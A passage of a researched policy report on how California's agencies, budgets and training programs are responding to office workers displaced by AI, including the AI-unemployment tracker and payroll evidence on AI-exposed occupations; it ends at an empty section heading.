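Credit for prior learning could help an experienced office worker a good deal. A marketer who has spent ten years managing budgets and analyzing campaign data should not have to take an introductory spreadsheet course, and each course she skips shortens her time without a salary. How much she gains depends on the new occupation, because marketing experience will not replace the clinical hours in a health program.

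University extension programs, such as UCLA Extension, are the continuing education arms of university campuses. They sell courses and professional certificates in subjects like data analysis, project management and digital marketing, often in the evening or online, so they suit someone with a degree who needs a specific new skill. The programs depend largely on student fees, so the worker usually pays, though a training account can help if the local board approves the certificate. Many of the courses are closer to upskilling than retraining, and a certificate in digital marketing is of doubtful value to someone who has just lost a marketing job to AI.

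Newsom has been trying to make these separate systems work together since 2023, when he ordered a Master Plan for Career Education. He released it in April 2025 with three budget proposals that could have cost over $105 million, according to LAist's *A ‘missed opportunity’*. He proposed more money for credit for prior learning, $50 million for a "career passport" that would digitally record verified education and skills, and $5 million for a body to coordinate education and job training across the state.

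Legislators agreed that the system was fragmented but did not agree that the plan would fix it. Al Muratsuchi, who chairs the Assembly's education committee, complained that colleges, adult schools and job centers compete for separate grants, which discourages them from cooperating. He wanted the plan to combine the funding. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, called the approach to the passport "largely unproven". A state official conceded that the coordinating body would lack the power to make most of the changes it recommended.

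As of June 2026, the coordinating council was about to meet and the state was still developing the passport. The passport's verified record could help a programmer who learned on the job and has no degree. It would not help a laid-off support agent choose among a dozen programs, which is a more immediate problem for most people who have just lost their jobs.

### Workforce Pell

The newest source of money is the federal Workforce Pell program. Since July 1, 2026, it has extended Pell Grants to courses that last at least eight but less than 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of instruction. A worker would finish such a course well within a regular 26-week unemployment claim, so they would not need a training extension.

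The size of the grant depends on the length of the course and the student's finances. The maximum regular Pell Grant was $7,395 for a full academic year in 2025–26, and students in short courses get only a fraction of that. This may be enough for an inexpensive community college course, but it would be far too little for a $12,000 programming course.

Regular Pell Grants exclude people with a bachelor's degree, which would rule out most programmers and many marketers. The law behind Workforce Pell appears to make people with a bachelor's degree eligible but still exclude those with a graduate degree. A college's financial aid office can confirm whether a student is eligible before they enroll.

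Income may be the bigger obstacle. Aid applications normally use tax information from two years earlier, so a programmer who used to earn $150,000 will look too well off for aid even if she now has no salary. Colleges can adjust for a job loss, but she has to ask. The outcome for the San Jose support agent would depend heavily on the size of her household.

California was not ready when Workforce Pell began. Governors have to certify which courses qualify, and the state also needed agreements with colleges and a way to process payments. Daisy Gonzales, who runs the California Student Aid Commission, said before the launch that the commission was "behind" and that students might wait weeks or months for money, according to Hoodline's *California's Workforce Pell Rush Already Running Late For 2026 Launch* (2026). By the end of May, the Assembly had passed AB 1534, which would set the state's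 rules for the grants, and the bill was waiting for a Senate committee.

Some of the delay comes from rules that protect students. A course must generally show that 70 percent of students finish and 70 percent find jobs, and that graduates earn above the poverty line. To check this, the state must match college records with payroll records. A course that matched WIOA's employment rate for dislocated workers in California would barely meet the placement standard. That standard also favors courses with a track record over new ones for people displaced by AI.

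Even when the system works, it may serve few people at first. Southwestern College in Chula Vista estimated that about 1,500 of its students, in some 50 programs, might be eligible. Fewer than half of California's community college students applied for financial aid in the previous year, and adults who last filled out an aid form 20 years ago may not think to apply.

### Less new money for training

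Newsom completed the 2026–27 budget on June 29, 2026, less than six weeks after signing the order. The State of California's *California State Budget* lists the main changes for the labor agencies, and none of them is for the AI playbook or for retraining office workers. These are the items for training:

| Item in the enacted budget | Amount for 2026–27 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce training and development | $18 million, one time | Hospitality workers, port workers, people leaving prison and other programs |
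| Apprenticeship training grants | $18.2 million, one time | Construction and related trades |
| Social Entrepreneurs for Economic Development | $10.8 million, one time | Immigrants and people with limited English who run or start businesses |

The $18 million includes money for a High Road partnership project, the Hospitality Training Academy. But the state is spending far less on new training grants than it did a few years ago. H.D. Palmer of the Department of Finance told Echelman in June that the budget then under discussion contained over $250 million in new workforce money, including for health care and construction. That is almost 90 percent less than in 2022–23, when the figure was over $2.2 billion.

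Echelman also reported that the California Workforce Development Board could lose a fifth of its staff, just as the order's reviews and recommendations were due.

Labor Secretary Stewart Knox acknowledged that there was "a little less money" but said this was because the state had invested so heavily from 2021 onward. He said the Labor Agency was now concentrating on the results and pointed to progress such as more high school students taking college classes and more people getting credit for work experience. Budget analyst Allison Hewitt had made a similar case to legislators in April. She said the state was not cutting the workforce board's budget but was adding no new funding after a "surge" of grants.

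María Elena Durazo, a Democratic state senator from Los Angeles, did not accept the distinction. "The bottom line is without funding, it's not a reality," she told Hewitt. A spokesperson for Newsom responded to the wider criticism by saying that his plans center on structural changes, which do not always need money.

Knox is right that a drop in new grants does not mean an equal drop in the number of people being trained. Grants last for years, and the Oakland center's current one runs until 2027. His argument works less well for office workers, because the state chose what to fund in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT had been around long enough to affect layoffs, and much of the money went to health care, construction and young people. Waiting for the results of those grants will not give a laid-off marketer a course unless she wants to enter a field they fund, such as health care or construction.

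Training money is short partly because of the state's own choices. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* puts General Fund tax revenue over three years at $18 billion more than Newsom had projected in January, and credits the AI industry with shoring up the budget. The $18 million for workforce training is one-thousandth of that increase. Legislators had other obligations, including $668.3 million in interest on the money California borrowed to pay unemployment benefits. Still, the state expects AI to displace workers and could have put more of the extra tax it is collecting from AI companies into training.

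Federal funding is also uncertain. California's labor departments have allocated $2.3 billion from WIOA and other federal grants since 2019, so federal cuts would quickly affect the job centers. In the spring of 2026, a House subcommittee approved a fiscal year 2027 bill that would cut WIOA's main grants to states by 62 percent, according to *FY27 House Labor HHS Education Subcommittee Proposes Steep Workforce Cuts* by NAWB, which represents local boards and opposes the cuts. The bill would end the youth program and nearly all of the adult program but leave the dislocated worker program largely intact.

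The San Jose agent could still be affected, because the adult and dislocated worker programs share job centers and staff. Without the adult money, the dislocated worker money would have to cover more of the rent and salaries, leaving less for courses. The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training funds, calculated that the bill would take back $712 million that Congress had already approved for the adult program, leaving it $164 million nationwide for the year.

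California's budget therefore does not match the "expanded workforce training" in Newsom's press release. Colleges may enroll more people, but the state has set aside no new money to retrain laid-off office workers if their number rises quickly.

### What happened with oil workers

In 2022 California set aside $30 million to retrain oil and gas workers who were losing their jobs as the state moved away from fossil fuels. EDD distributes the money through the Displaced Oil and Gas Workers Fund, which gives grants to local boards, unions and other groups in Kern, Contra Costa and Los Angeles counties. The grantees are supposed to guide workers into jobs that match their skills and pay comparable wages, according to EDD's *DOGWF SFP Award* (2024).

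Only about 500 of the roughly 1,700 workers who could benefit had taken part by May 2026, Echelman reported, citing a legislative analysis of a bill to extend the program. The January budget chapter gives a similar figure, 1,725, for the number of workers the grants were meant to help, so the fund had reached about 29 percent of its target. The share of all displaced oil workers who took part could be higher or lower, and these figures don't show how many turned down the free retraining.

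The count was 424 in January, and KQED later reported more than 630, citing state records. The organizations with the grants say they have helped closer to a thousand. Even that would be well short of the target, and supporters of the fund told KQED that it was not doing enough.

Progress has been slow partly because the money arrived late. Although the fund was in the 2022 budget, EDD did not announce the main grants, worth $26.8 million, until February 2024. The organizations then had to hire staff, find workers and arrange courses. Assemblymember Damon Connolly's bill, AB 2157, would give them more time by removing the program's end date of July 1, 2027, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2157* (2026). Under the bill as introduced, the University of California, Berkeley's Labor Center would also have worked on the program under contract with EDD, according to the Assembly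 Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2157* (2026).

Office workers would face the same delay if the Legislature created a fund for them. A support agent laid off the day the governor signed the budget could use up her unemployment benefits long before the first course opened. This is a strong argument for putting any new money into existing training accounts, which local boards can already use, instead of designing another grant program.

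The timing of layoffs probably also kept the numbers low. Valero planned to close its Benicia refinery by April 2026, more than two years after EDD announced the grants. Someone earning refinery wages has little reason to leave early for a course and a lower starting salary. Many office workers will also wait, especially programmers, who have the most to lose by leaving too soon, and people who hope that AI will change their job without eliminating it.

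Finding comparable pay is another likely obstacle. Refineries pay well for skills that few other employers need, and a worker who can't match the old wage may wait for another oil job. Programmers are in a similar position. Support agents can match their old pay more easily, since many other jobs pay about $28 an hour, so a fund for them might fill its places faster.

The oil workers had it easier in other ways. A refinery closes on a known date at a known site, and often a union can identify everyone affected. Office layoffs happen a few people at a time across thousands of employers, and some of the people affected work from home in another county. The state would have to work harder to find them, even if it knew which layoffs AI had caused.

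Oil workers also had other trades they could move into. When EDD gave a separate $3 million to help people affected by the Benicia closure, it emphasized apprenticeships for plumbers, pipefitters, electricians and other trades, according to EDD's *California invests $3 million to support workers and businesses*. Those apprenticeships already existed, and a refinery mechanic has many of the skills they require. Marketers have no equivalent system. A marketer could move into health care or a building trade, but she would have to learn most of the skills from the beginning.

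By January 2026, the state had awarded $27.7 million in these grants for a planned 1,725 workers, or about $16,000 each. That is at least twice what a typical training account pays. Helping 10,000 office workers at that rate would cost about $160 million, nearly nine times the $18 million the workforce board received for all its new training programs in 2026–27.

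## How the agencies have carried out the order

Six months after Newsom signed the order, a laid-off office worker could take a free AI course lasting a few hours and look up unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations. A guide for local boards was still being designed. The Labor Agency's review of training programs and its recommendations on connecting people with courses do not appear to be public.

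State officials often list these projects together, although some of them began before the order.

| Measure | Started | Connection to the order | Latest public state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-unemployment tracker | July 2026 | EDD calls it a response to the order | Online |
| AI Workforce Blueprint | June 2026 | Its writers call it "anchored in" the order | In design |
| AI-Ready California | July 2026 | None stated at the launch | Open to anyone |
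| California Volunteers placements for job seekers | August 2026 | Matches a task in section 3(c) | Offered through job training services |
| Career Passport | Before the order | Part of the Master Plan for Career Education | Vendor trials, due to end August 24 |
| Technology companies' AI courses at public colleges | Before the order | Newsom lists them in the order as existing work | Under way |
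| Reports due in August, October and November | After the order | Required by sections 1, 3(d) and 5 | No public version found |

### The AI Workforce Blueprint

In June 2026 EDD chose the California Workforce Association, a membership group for local boards, to write an AI strategy for all 45 of them. The grant is worth $749,938 and comes entirely from the US Department of Labor, according to EDD's *California Invests in the Future*. It pays for planning, and the same amount would cover about 125 training accounts at Oakland's $6,000 cap.

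The association calls the strategy the California AI Workforce Blueprint. In its project charter, *How we co-design California's AI Workforce Blueprint*, it promises a "practical, field-tested framework" that any board and its job centers can adopt. Adoption is therefore voluntary, unless EDD later turns parts of the Blueprint into rules.

Three local boards are helping to design the blueprint for $50,000 each, a fifth of the grant in total. The association's application form, *Co-design the Blueprint with us*, lists their duties over about 12 months. Each board co-hosts two meetings with local workers and employers, one to gather early input and one to vet the work near the end. The association covers the costs and pays participants a stipend. The boards also attend monthly meetings and two in-person design sessions, and check in with EDD and the Labor Agency every quarter. The other 42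 boards can contribute through monthly online events.

The association scheduled the first design meeting for August 12 and the first local meetings for August 31 to September 4. The three boards were to meet on September 8, at the Meeting of the Minds conference, to interpret what they had heard and start designing. Because September 7 was Labor Day, a board that held its local meeting on Friday, September 4, would have no working day to review its notes before the conference.

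Meetings like these are a good way to find faults in procedures. A support agent who missed the deadline for a training extension can explain how it happened, and a job center can fix the procedure cheaply. But the meetings can't establish which courses raise earnings. That requires comparing wage records for past trainees with those for similar people who did not train, and the charter does not mention such an analysis.

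The association also told applicants that the ideal person to lead a board's work would be "optimistic about AI for workers", presumably because it wanted people who would engage with the technology. But a guide for people who have lost their jobs to AI would benefit from the input of a few pessimists, who may be quicker to ask what happens if the trainees' next occupation shrinks too.

In early November, the charter still listed the August and September meetings as upcoming. It did not name the three boards or include a draft. If the work takes 12 months from the first meeting, the Blueprint will be finished around August 2027, seven months after Newsom leaves office. The federal grant may help the project continue under the next governor, since the work does not depend on new state money.

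### Is the Blueprint the AI playbook?

The order requires EDD to write a playbook in partnership with local boards. The association's Blueprint is probably that playbook, although EDD did not say so when it announced the grant. The association is writing the Blueprint in roughly the way the order describes, and no separate EDD playbook appears to be public.

EDD's announcement does not mention the order, and the word "playbook" does not appear in the charter. In a later statement, *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, EDD presented the unemployment tracker as its response to the order, then added that the state had "also" invested in a strategy for local boards.

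The two documents could differ considerably in content. The order calls for strategies for dislocated workers from AI-exposed occupations. The Blueprint is broader and also covers how businesses use AI and how AI changes the boards' own services. A board could adopt plenty of advice on using chatbots at the front desk without gaining a better way to decide whether a laid-off support agent is unlikely to return to her occupation.

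EDD now has better information for that decision than it had in May. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published categories of occupations based on their exposure to AI, and EDD is working to combine measures like these with California's employment data. If the Blueprint included a list of exposed occupations, job center staff would still have to check local vacancies, because employers may be hiring in a highly exposed occupation.

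EDD has paid the association to advise local boards before. In 2024 it awarded the association $250,000 in federal money to help with Rapid Response, according to EDD's *California Awards $250,000 to Support Workers and Businesses to Stay Competitive*. One aim was to make better use of Rapid Response money. Boards still left some of that money unspent in 2024–25, but it was too early to judge the advice by that year's spending. Later figures will help show whether boards act on such guidance.

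### AI literacy before and after the order

The order also directs EDD to advise local boards on using WIOA money for AI literacy. The US Department of Labor had been encouraging this since August 2025, when *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* urged boards to teach AI skills through the youth, adult and dislocated worker programs.

Under the federal guidance, a board can provide AI literacy as an individualized career service to people whose chances of getting or keeping a job it would improve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor*. The board could then pay for the lessons from its budget for career advice instead of its training accounts. Both come from the same federal allocation, but a short AI course would not directly take a place from someone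 retraining as a pharmacy technician.

The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) followed with an AI literacy framework in February. In April, seven weeks before the order, EDD told its partners about a free federal course delivered by text message (*DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course*, 2026). The course takes about ten minutes a day for seven days.

On July 14, 2026, the Labor Agency announced California's own course, AI-Ready California, a free online program that leads to a "micro-credential", a certificate for a small amount of learning. The first group was to be 500 people in the San Diego area, according to the Labor Agency's *California launches first-in-nation AI literacy micro-credential program*. Some were to be community college students, and the rest unemployment claimants in the federal Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment program.

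Including those claimants was sensible because this program already requires them to attend EDD reemployment appointments, where an adviser can also tell them about other training. The Labor Agency did not say how the 500 places were divided between claimants and students.

The agency credits the course to a board of California State University and industry representatives, with Amazon Web Services and the education software company Instructure among the partners. The James Irvine Foundation, a California charity, supported it. The launch announcement does not mention the order. The course was ready less than eight weeks after Newsom signed the order, and with this many partners, it was almost certainly in preparation beforehand.

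By December anyone could register for the course, including people outside California. It takes two to four hours, according to San Diego State University's *AI-Ready California*, and students can stop and return whenever they like. The course covers how AI systems work, along with bias, privacy and environmental impact. The practical parts cover résumés, interview preparation, writing at work and automating tasks.

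The course has no published results. The college district headlined its July article *SDCCD students among the first to earn AI literacy micro-credentials* (2026), but the text gives no number of graduates and describes participants who "will access the training". The university's course page has no completion figures either. Because the course is so short, even a high completion rate would be weak evidence that it helps. A more useful test would be whether the claimants found work sooner, or at better pay, than similar San Diego claimants who were not offered the course.

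### What a short AI course can do

For a worker whose occupation is changing but still has openings, a few hours of training can be worthwhile. A marketing assistant who has avoided AI tools could learn enough to discuss them in an interview and decide whether to study further. Many employers leave people to learn this on their own. *How Workforce Development Programs are meeting workers' needs in the AI era* (Soriano, 2026) reports that only 37 percent of workers in a survey by the nonprofit Jobs for the Future said their employer offered AI training. The share who said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI at work fell from 45 percent in 2024 to 36 percent.

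The job search lessons could also help people changing occupations. A support agent applying for work at a hospital has to describe her experience in terms the hospital will understand, and an AI system is good at writing a first draft.

But the course can't bring back lost jobs. If an employer needs five people to supervise the AI system that replaced 60 support agents, training all 60 may affect which five it keeps, and the other 55 still have to find other work. If the course helps one of them get a job elsewhere ahead of another applicant, she is better off, but the number of people out of work is the same.

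Employers also learn little from the certificate, which is free, aimed at beginners, and can be earned by anyone in an afternoon, although the Labor Agency says it can "signal AI literacy to employers". It is even less useful to a laid-off programmer, who has probably used AI coding tools for years.

AI-Ready California's main limit for people who need a new occupation is its short length. The shortest course that can qualify for a Workforce Pell grant has 150 hours of instruction, almost 40 times the longest estimate for this one. Nursing programs and apprenticeships take much longer still. In the Jobs for the Future survey, 44 percent of workers aged 16 to 34 had considered changing careers because of AI. Anyone who changes careers will need to know which occupations are hiring, what they pay and how to afford the training, none of which the course description covers.

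### The reports to the governor

Office workers could have learned more about their prospects from three of the order's tasks: the research review due on August 19, the training review due on October 15, and the recommendations due on November 17 for connecting people with courses.

No public version of any of the three results was found as of early December. The agencies may still have finished them all on time, since Executive Order N-6-26 does not require publication. So there is no way to tell what the agencies concluded about customer support, marketing, sales or programming, or whether they looked at those occupations separately.

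The order gave the Labor Agency a heavy workload for its size: eight assignments, some of them shared, all due within 180 days. The agency has about 40 employees, not counting those in the departments it oversees, according to its *2026 - 2029 Strategic Plan* (2026). In that plan, which it drafted three months before the order, the agency says it intends to share progress reports publicly to build trust. Publishing the training review would be an easy way to do that.

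Keeping such advice private may make officials franker about failing programs, because the managers of those programs will not read the report. But local boards are choosing courses now, and if the Labor Agency has worked out which professions are growing, a career adviser in San Jose could use that list this week.

On November 18, the day after the training recommendations were due, Newsom released a different set of AI recommendations, under a separate order on AI safety that he signed in September. They cover independent oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdowns of dangerous models, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). In that statement, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to build on the safety proposals and to move quickly with the Legislature from January. The statement does not mention job training.

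Legislators acted on layoff notices without waiting for the Labor Agency, which had until November 17 to recommend changes to the state's WARN Act. SB 951, the law that adds AI information to the notices, leaves the size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Covering smaller layoffs would matter more for office workers, but if the agency recommended it, legislators would have to pass another bill.

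### Projects that were already under way

The Career Passport, Newsom's planned digital record of skills, predates the order. In June 2026 the state began having real users test versions from four vendors. The tests were to run until August 24 and help the state choose a final vendor, according to the Governor of California's *California's Career Passport to connect qualified workers to employment* (2026).

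The passport would do little for a support agent who has to change occupation, because verified customer support experience is worth most to employers who still hire for customer support. Its value also depends on whether employers accept the record, which a trial with four competing vendors can only begin to test.

The technology companies' agreements to expand AI literacy training at public colleges also predate the order. They are more like AI-Ready California than a retraining program for people leaving an occupation.

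California State University has committed heavily to this kind of teaching. LAist's *Cal State goes all in on AI* (2026) reports that the university expects AI to transform the workplace and wants students to learn to use it before they graduate, though some students looking for jobs are skeptical. Both the plan and the doubts concern people at the start of their careers, and a 45-year-old marketer would have to enroll to benefit.

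The order only asked colleges to consider doing more. But a law that Newsom signed on September 30 requires public colleges and universities to create AI training for students, faculty and staff, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). His office presents the law as building on the May order. The law leaves out people who have lost their jobs and are not enrolled.

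### What local boards can offer now

Some local boards are starting to adapt to AI. The Irvine Foundation gives them grants to try approaches that public funding does not usually cover, and its staff write that AI has prompted grantees to think about how to support workers better. The California Workforce Association asked boards for examples of AI projects to present at its September conference. The charter does not list any examples, so it does not show how many boards have a service for laid-off office workers.

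In August, EDD encouraged job training staff to include volunteer and paid service placements in their plans for clients, according to *California Volunteers Offers Work Experience and Paid Service Roles* (2026). This closely matches the order's request for service opportunities that give unemployed people relevant experience. A laid-off marketer who wants to work for a charity could use a placement to get a reference and find out whether she likes the work. If the role is unpaid, she will need savings or unemployment benefits to live on.

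Boards can also help before a layoff by spending up to 20 percent of their adult and dislocated worker money on training people who still have jobs, according to *The Opportunity*, part of the California Workforce Association's toolkit on preventing layoffs. The San Jose support agent could have trained for another role at the software company while it was still planning to automate her department, if the company had told the board about its plans early and had another role to offer her.

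## What unemployment claims and payroll records show about office jobs

To choose courses, local boards need to know which office workers are losing their jobs and which would struggle to find new ones. The state's main new source of this information is the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, a public dashboard that Newsom announced on June 25, 2026, five weeks after ordering one. The California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research institute at the University of California, built it with EDD. The state hopes it will show where workers most need help such as retraining, according to the Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026).

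### How the tracker measures exposure

People who apply for unemployment benefits pick their last occupation from a drop-down menu. The lab gives each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how much of the work AI can do or already does. It then counts the claims each month from occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as customer service representatives and software developers. Truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter.

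The lab uses two kinds of score. One, potential exposure, measures what AI could do. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. The scores come from research published in 2024 and may now be too low, because AI has improved a great deal since.

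Observed exposure measures what people use AI for by adding up the shares of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that involve each of an occupation's tasks. In the technical appendix to the lab's June report, Hyman and colleagues give computer programmers a potential score of 95 percent and an observed score of 6.16 percent. The observed score is roughly programming's share of everything people did with Claude, not the share of a programmer's work that AI does.

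The two measures can differ widely. Data entry clerks, for example, score 89.3 percent on potential exposure but 0.02 percent on observed exposure. A company that automates data entry would probably buy software instead of having its clerks chat with Claude, so the low observed score is weak evidence that the clerks' jobs are safe.

The drop-down menu's broad categories are a bigger problem. One of them, "computing and account-recording occupations", covers bookkeepers, bank tellers, office clerks, stock clerks and sports umpires. The lab gives everyone in it the same average score, 0.533, which is above the cutoff of 0.49 for high exposure. A laid-off stock clerk in this category therefore counts as highly exposed, although stock clerks alone score 0.182.

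The dashboard breaks claims down by age, education, gender, industry, race and region, but not by occupation. Local boards already use these regions for planning under WIOA, so a board can see whether claims from AI-exposed workers are rising in its region, but not whether they come from support agents or programmers. Publishing the larger occupation categories would make the dashboard much more useful for choosing courses.

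The California Employment Development Department says the US Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own exposure categories alongside its ten-year employment projections. A career adviser can therefore compare the two.

### No statewide surge through October

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026. By the study's measure of potential exposure, these occupations produced 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19. The researchers do not consider the increase statistically significant.

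They did find increases in three overlapping groups:

- **College graduates.** Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were still about 16,000.
- **The San Francisco Bay Area.** Claims from exposed occupations rose by more than 50 percent and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. The region includes San Jose.
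- **Technology industries.** Exposed claims rose sharply in 2023 in the Information and Professional Services sectors. Those in Information have since returned to earlier levels, according to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss*.

AI is a poor explanation for the 2023 peak. ChatGPT had been out for only eight months, and technology companies were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure score of claims began to rise months before ChatGPT came out. By May 2026, about two-thirds of the increase among graduates had reversed, although part of that decline may be seasonal. Hyman and colleagues also attribute the initial rise mainly to the aftermath of the pandemic, but find it harder to explain why claims from these groups are still high three years later.

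The tracker can detect AI layoffs when they are large enough. The researchers examined unemployment claims from workers at six big employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly from people in occupations highly exposed to AI, and about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

At that rate, the 60 support agents laid off by the San Jose company would file about 35 claims. Workers in exposed occupations file around 50,000 a month statewide, so about 70 companies would have to make similar layoffs in one month to raise the total by 5 percent. AI could therefore displace a few thousand office workers without visibly changing the statewide figures.

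The newest update, for October 2026, shows a small fall. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) gives these three-month averages, both adjusted for the season:

| Claims from high-exposure occupations | Three months to September | Three months to October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | 50,500 | 49,800 | −1.3% |
| Observed exposure | 65,800 | 64,500 | −2.0% |

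The lab considers changes of this size normal. It plans to release the November figures on December 17.

The September update reports a modest monthly rise in claims but a fall in the three-month average, from 52,200 to 49,900 on the potential measure. Both can be true because the two comparisons cover different months and only the monthly figure is seasonally adjusted.

Seasonal adjustment removes the change that usually happens at a given time of year. Suppose claims usually fall from 50,000 in August to 45,000 in September, but this year they fall only to 46,000. The raw number drops, but the adjusted number rises because claims fell less than usual.

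The August average covers June through August and the September average covers July through September, so they differ only because September replaced June. The average fell by 2,300, which means September had about 6,900 fewer raw claims than June, but this is little evidence of whether September was worse than August. The lab switched to seasonally adjusted averages in October, so the October figure of 49,800 is not comparable with the August figure of 52,200.

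### People who do not file claims

The tracker picks up layoffs that are too small for a WARN notice, as long as the workers apply for benefits.

The tracker doesn't count a freelance copywriter who loses all her clients to AI, because self-employed people generally can't claim unemployment benefits. It also misses a graduate who applies for 200 marketing jobs and gets none, because she has no earnings to base a claim on. A programmer who waits for six months' severance to run out before filing shows up half a year late. The tracker also misses people who find another job quickly, though they need retraining less.

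The graduates who were not hired matter most for interpreting the results, because an employer can shrink a department by leaving vacancies unfilled, without laying anyone off. If companies are using AI mainly to avoid filling vacancies, unemployment claims could stay flat for years while the number of office jobs falls. Payroll records can show whether this is happening.

### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

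In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They ranked occupations by potential exposure to AI, divided them into five groups and followed employment at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in the three less exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

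The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. This fits the lack of a surge in the California tracker, since people who were never hired do not file for unemployment.

The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to learn, check their work or improve a draft.

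There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs also tend to need a degree, and when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two studies that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose in 2022 but before ChatGPT's release.

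The gap is only about 2 percentage points in the government's American Community Survey between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Many office workers are in those industries, so the result is more credible for them than for the economy as a whole.

The payroll results are also a problem for public training, which focuses on people who have been laid off. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job in marketing does not meet the definition of a dislocated worker. She could apply to WIOA's adult program through the same job center, but the House bill would nearly eliminate that program.

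Older workers could face a similar problem after they retrain. A 45-year-old marketer who takes a bookkeeping course competes for the entry-level jobs that employers are cutting. Her experience may help, but the payroll study groups people by age, not by time in the occupation, so it does not show how career changers fare.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks than skills they learn through practice. If so, an apprenticeship or a course with a long work placement is a safer choice than a course made up entirely of lessons. The evidence about textbook knowledge is weak, because the pattern is no longer statistically significant after the researchers account for education.

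### Where office workers could move

Neither the tracker nor the payroll study follows people into their next occupation. The likely moves have to be inferred from which jobs use similar skills. The groups in the payroll study show how much a move would reduce a worker's exposure to AI:

| Exposure group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Most exposed | Customer service representatives, marketing specialists, programmers, software developers, many sales representatives, receptionists, office clerks, bookkeepers |
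| Second | Marketing managers, sales managers, technical sales representatives, real estate agents, pharmacy technicians |
| Middle | Retail salespeople, registered nurses, medical assistants, schoolteachers |
| Fourth | Nursing assistants, phlebotomists (who draw blood), electricians, cashiers |
| Least exposed | Home health aides, surgical technologists, plumbers |

Many of the easiest job changes for an office worker are to other jobs in the group most exposed to AI. These changes take little training because the new job resembles the old one, but that similarity also means AI can do much of the new job.

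### Customer support

The evidence of a problem is clearest in customer support. Its workers are in the group most exposed to AI, and their tasks are among those people most often hand over to AI completely, according to Anthropic's data from September 2025 to April 2026. SIEPR reports that employment of the youngest agents has fallen notably since late 2022, while employment of older agents has held steady or grown.

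One study in SIEPR's review found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of support agents by 15 percent. New and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues an hour, while the best agents did not improve. With a 15 percent gain, a company could handle the same number of customer questions with about 13 percent fewer agents, or keep them all and answer faster. Because the assistant made beginners more useful, it does not by itself explain why companies hire fewer of them. Systems that answer customers without an agent are a more likely reason.

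A support agent could most easily become a receptionist, bank teller, office clerk or hospital patient representative, and these jobs are all in the group most exposed to AI. Retail sales is less exposed but often pays less.

The pharmacy technician course that the San Jose agent chose would move her down only one AI exposure group. It could still be a reasonable choice, because pharmacies still need people to handle medicines and exposure doesn't necessarily lead to job loss. But job centers that steer people toward "health care" as a safe field should look at individual occupations. Medical assistants, phlebotomists and surgical technologists are less exposed than pharmacy technicians, while medical secretaries are as exposed as support agents.

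The jobs least exposed to AI are not always attractive. Employment of home health aides has grown more among workers aged 22 to 25 than in any other age group, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026). But home care is physically demanding and usually pays far less than the $28 an hour the San Jose agent earned.

### Programming

Programmers are also in the most exposed group, but the evidence on their employment is mixed. Employment of young software developers has fallen since 2022, while older developers have done better. In a March 2026 study that SIEPR cites, employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly. Over the year to July 2026, online job postings grew faster for developers than for other occupations.

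The postings are encouraging for experienced programmers who have lost their jobs, but less so for junior programmers, because openings for senior engineers are not entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

A programmer would typically look at systems analysis, information security, network administration or IT project management, all of which are also in the group most exposed to AI. They may still be good choices, since the programmer already has many of the skills and could start with a short course. But moving to one of these jobs is closer to upskilling than retraining, and it offers little protection if AI starts to replace technical staff more generally.

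An experienced programmer may benefit more from time to look for work than from training for a new occupation. A six-month course that leads to a $43,000 job would be a poor choice for someone who could find another programming job in that time.

### Marketing and sales

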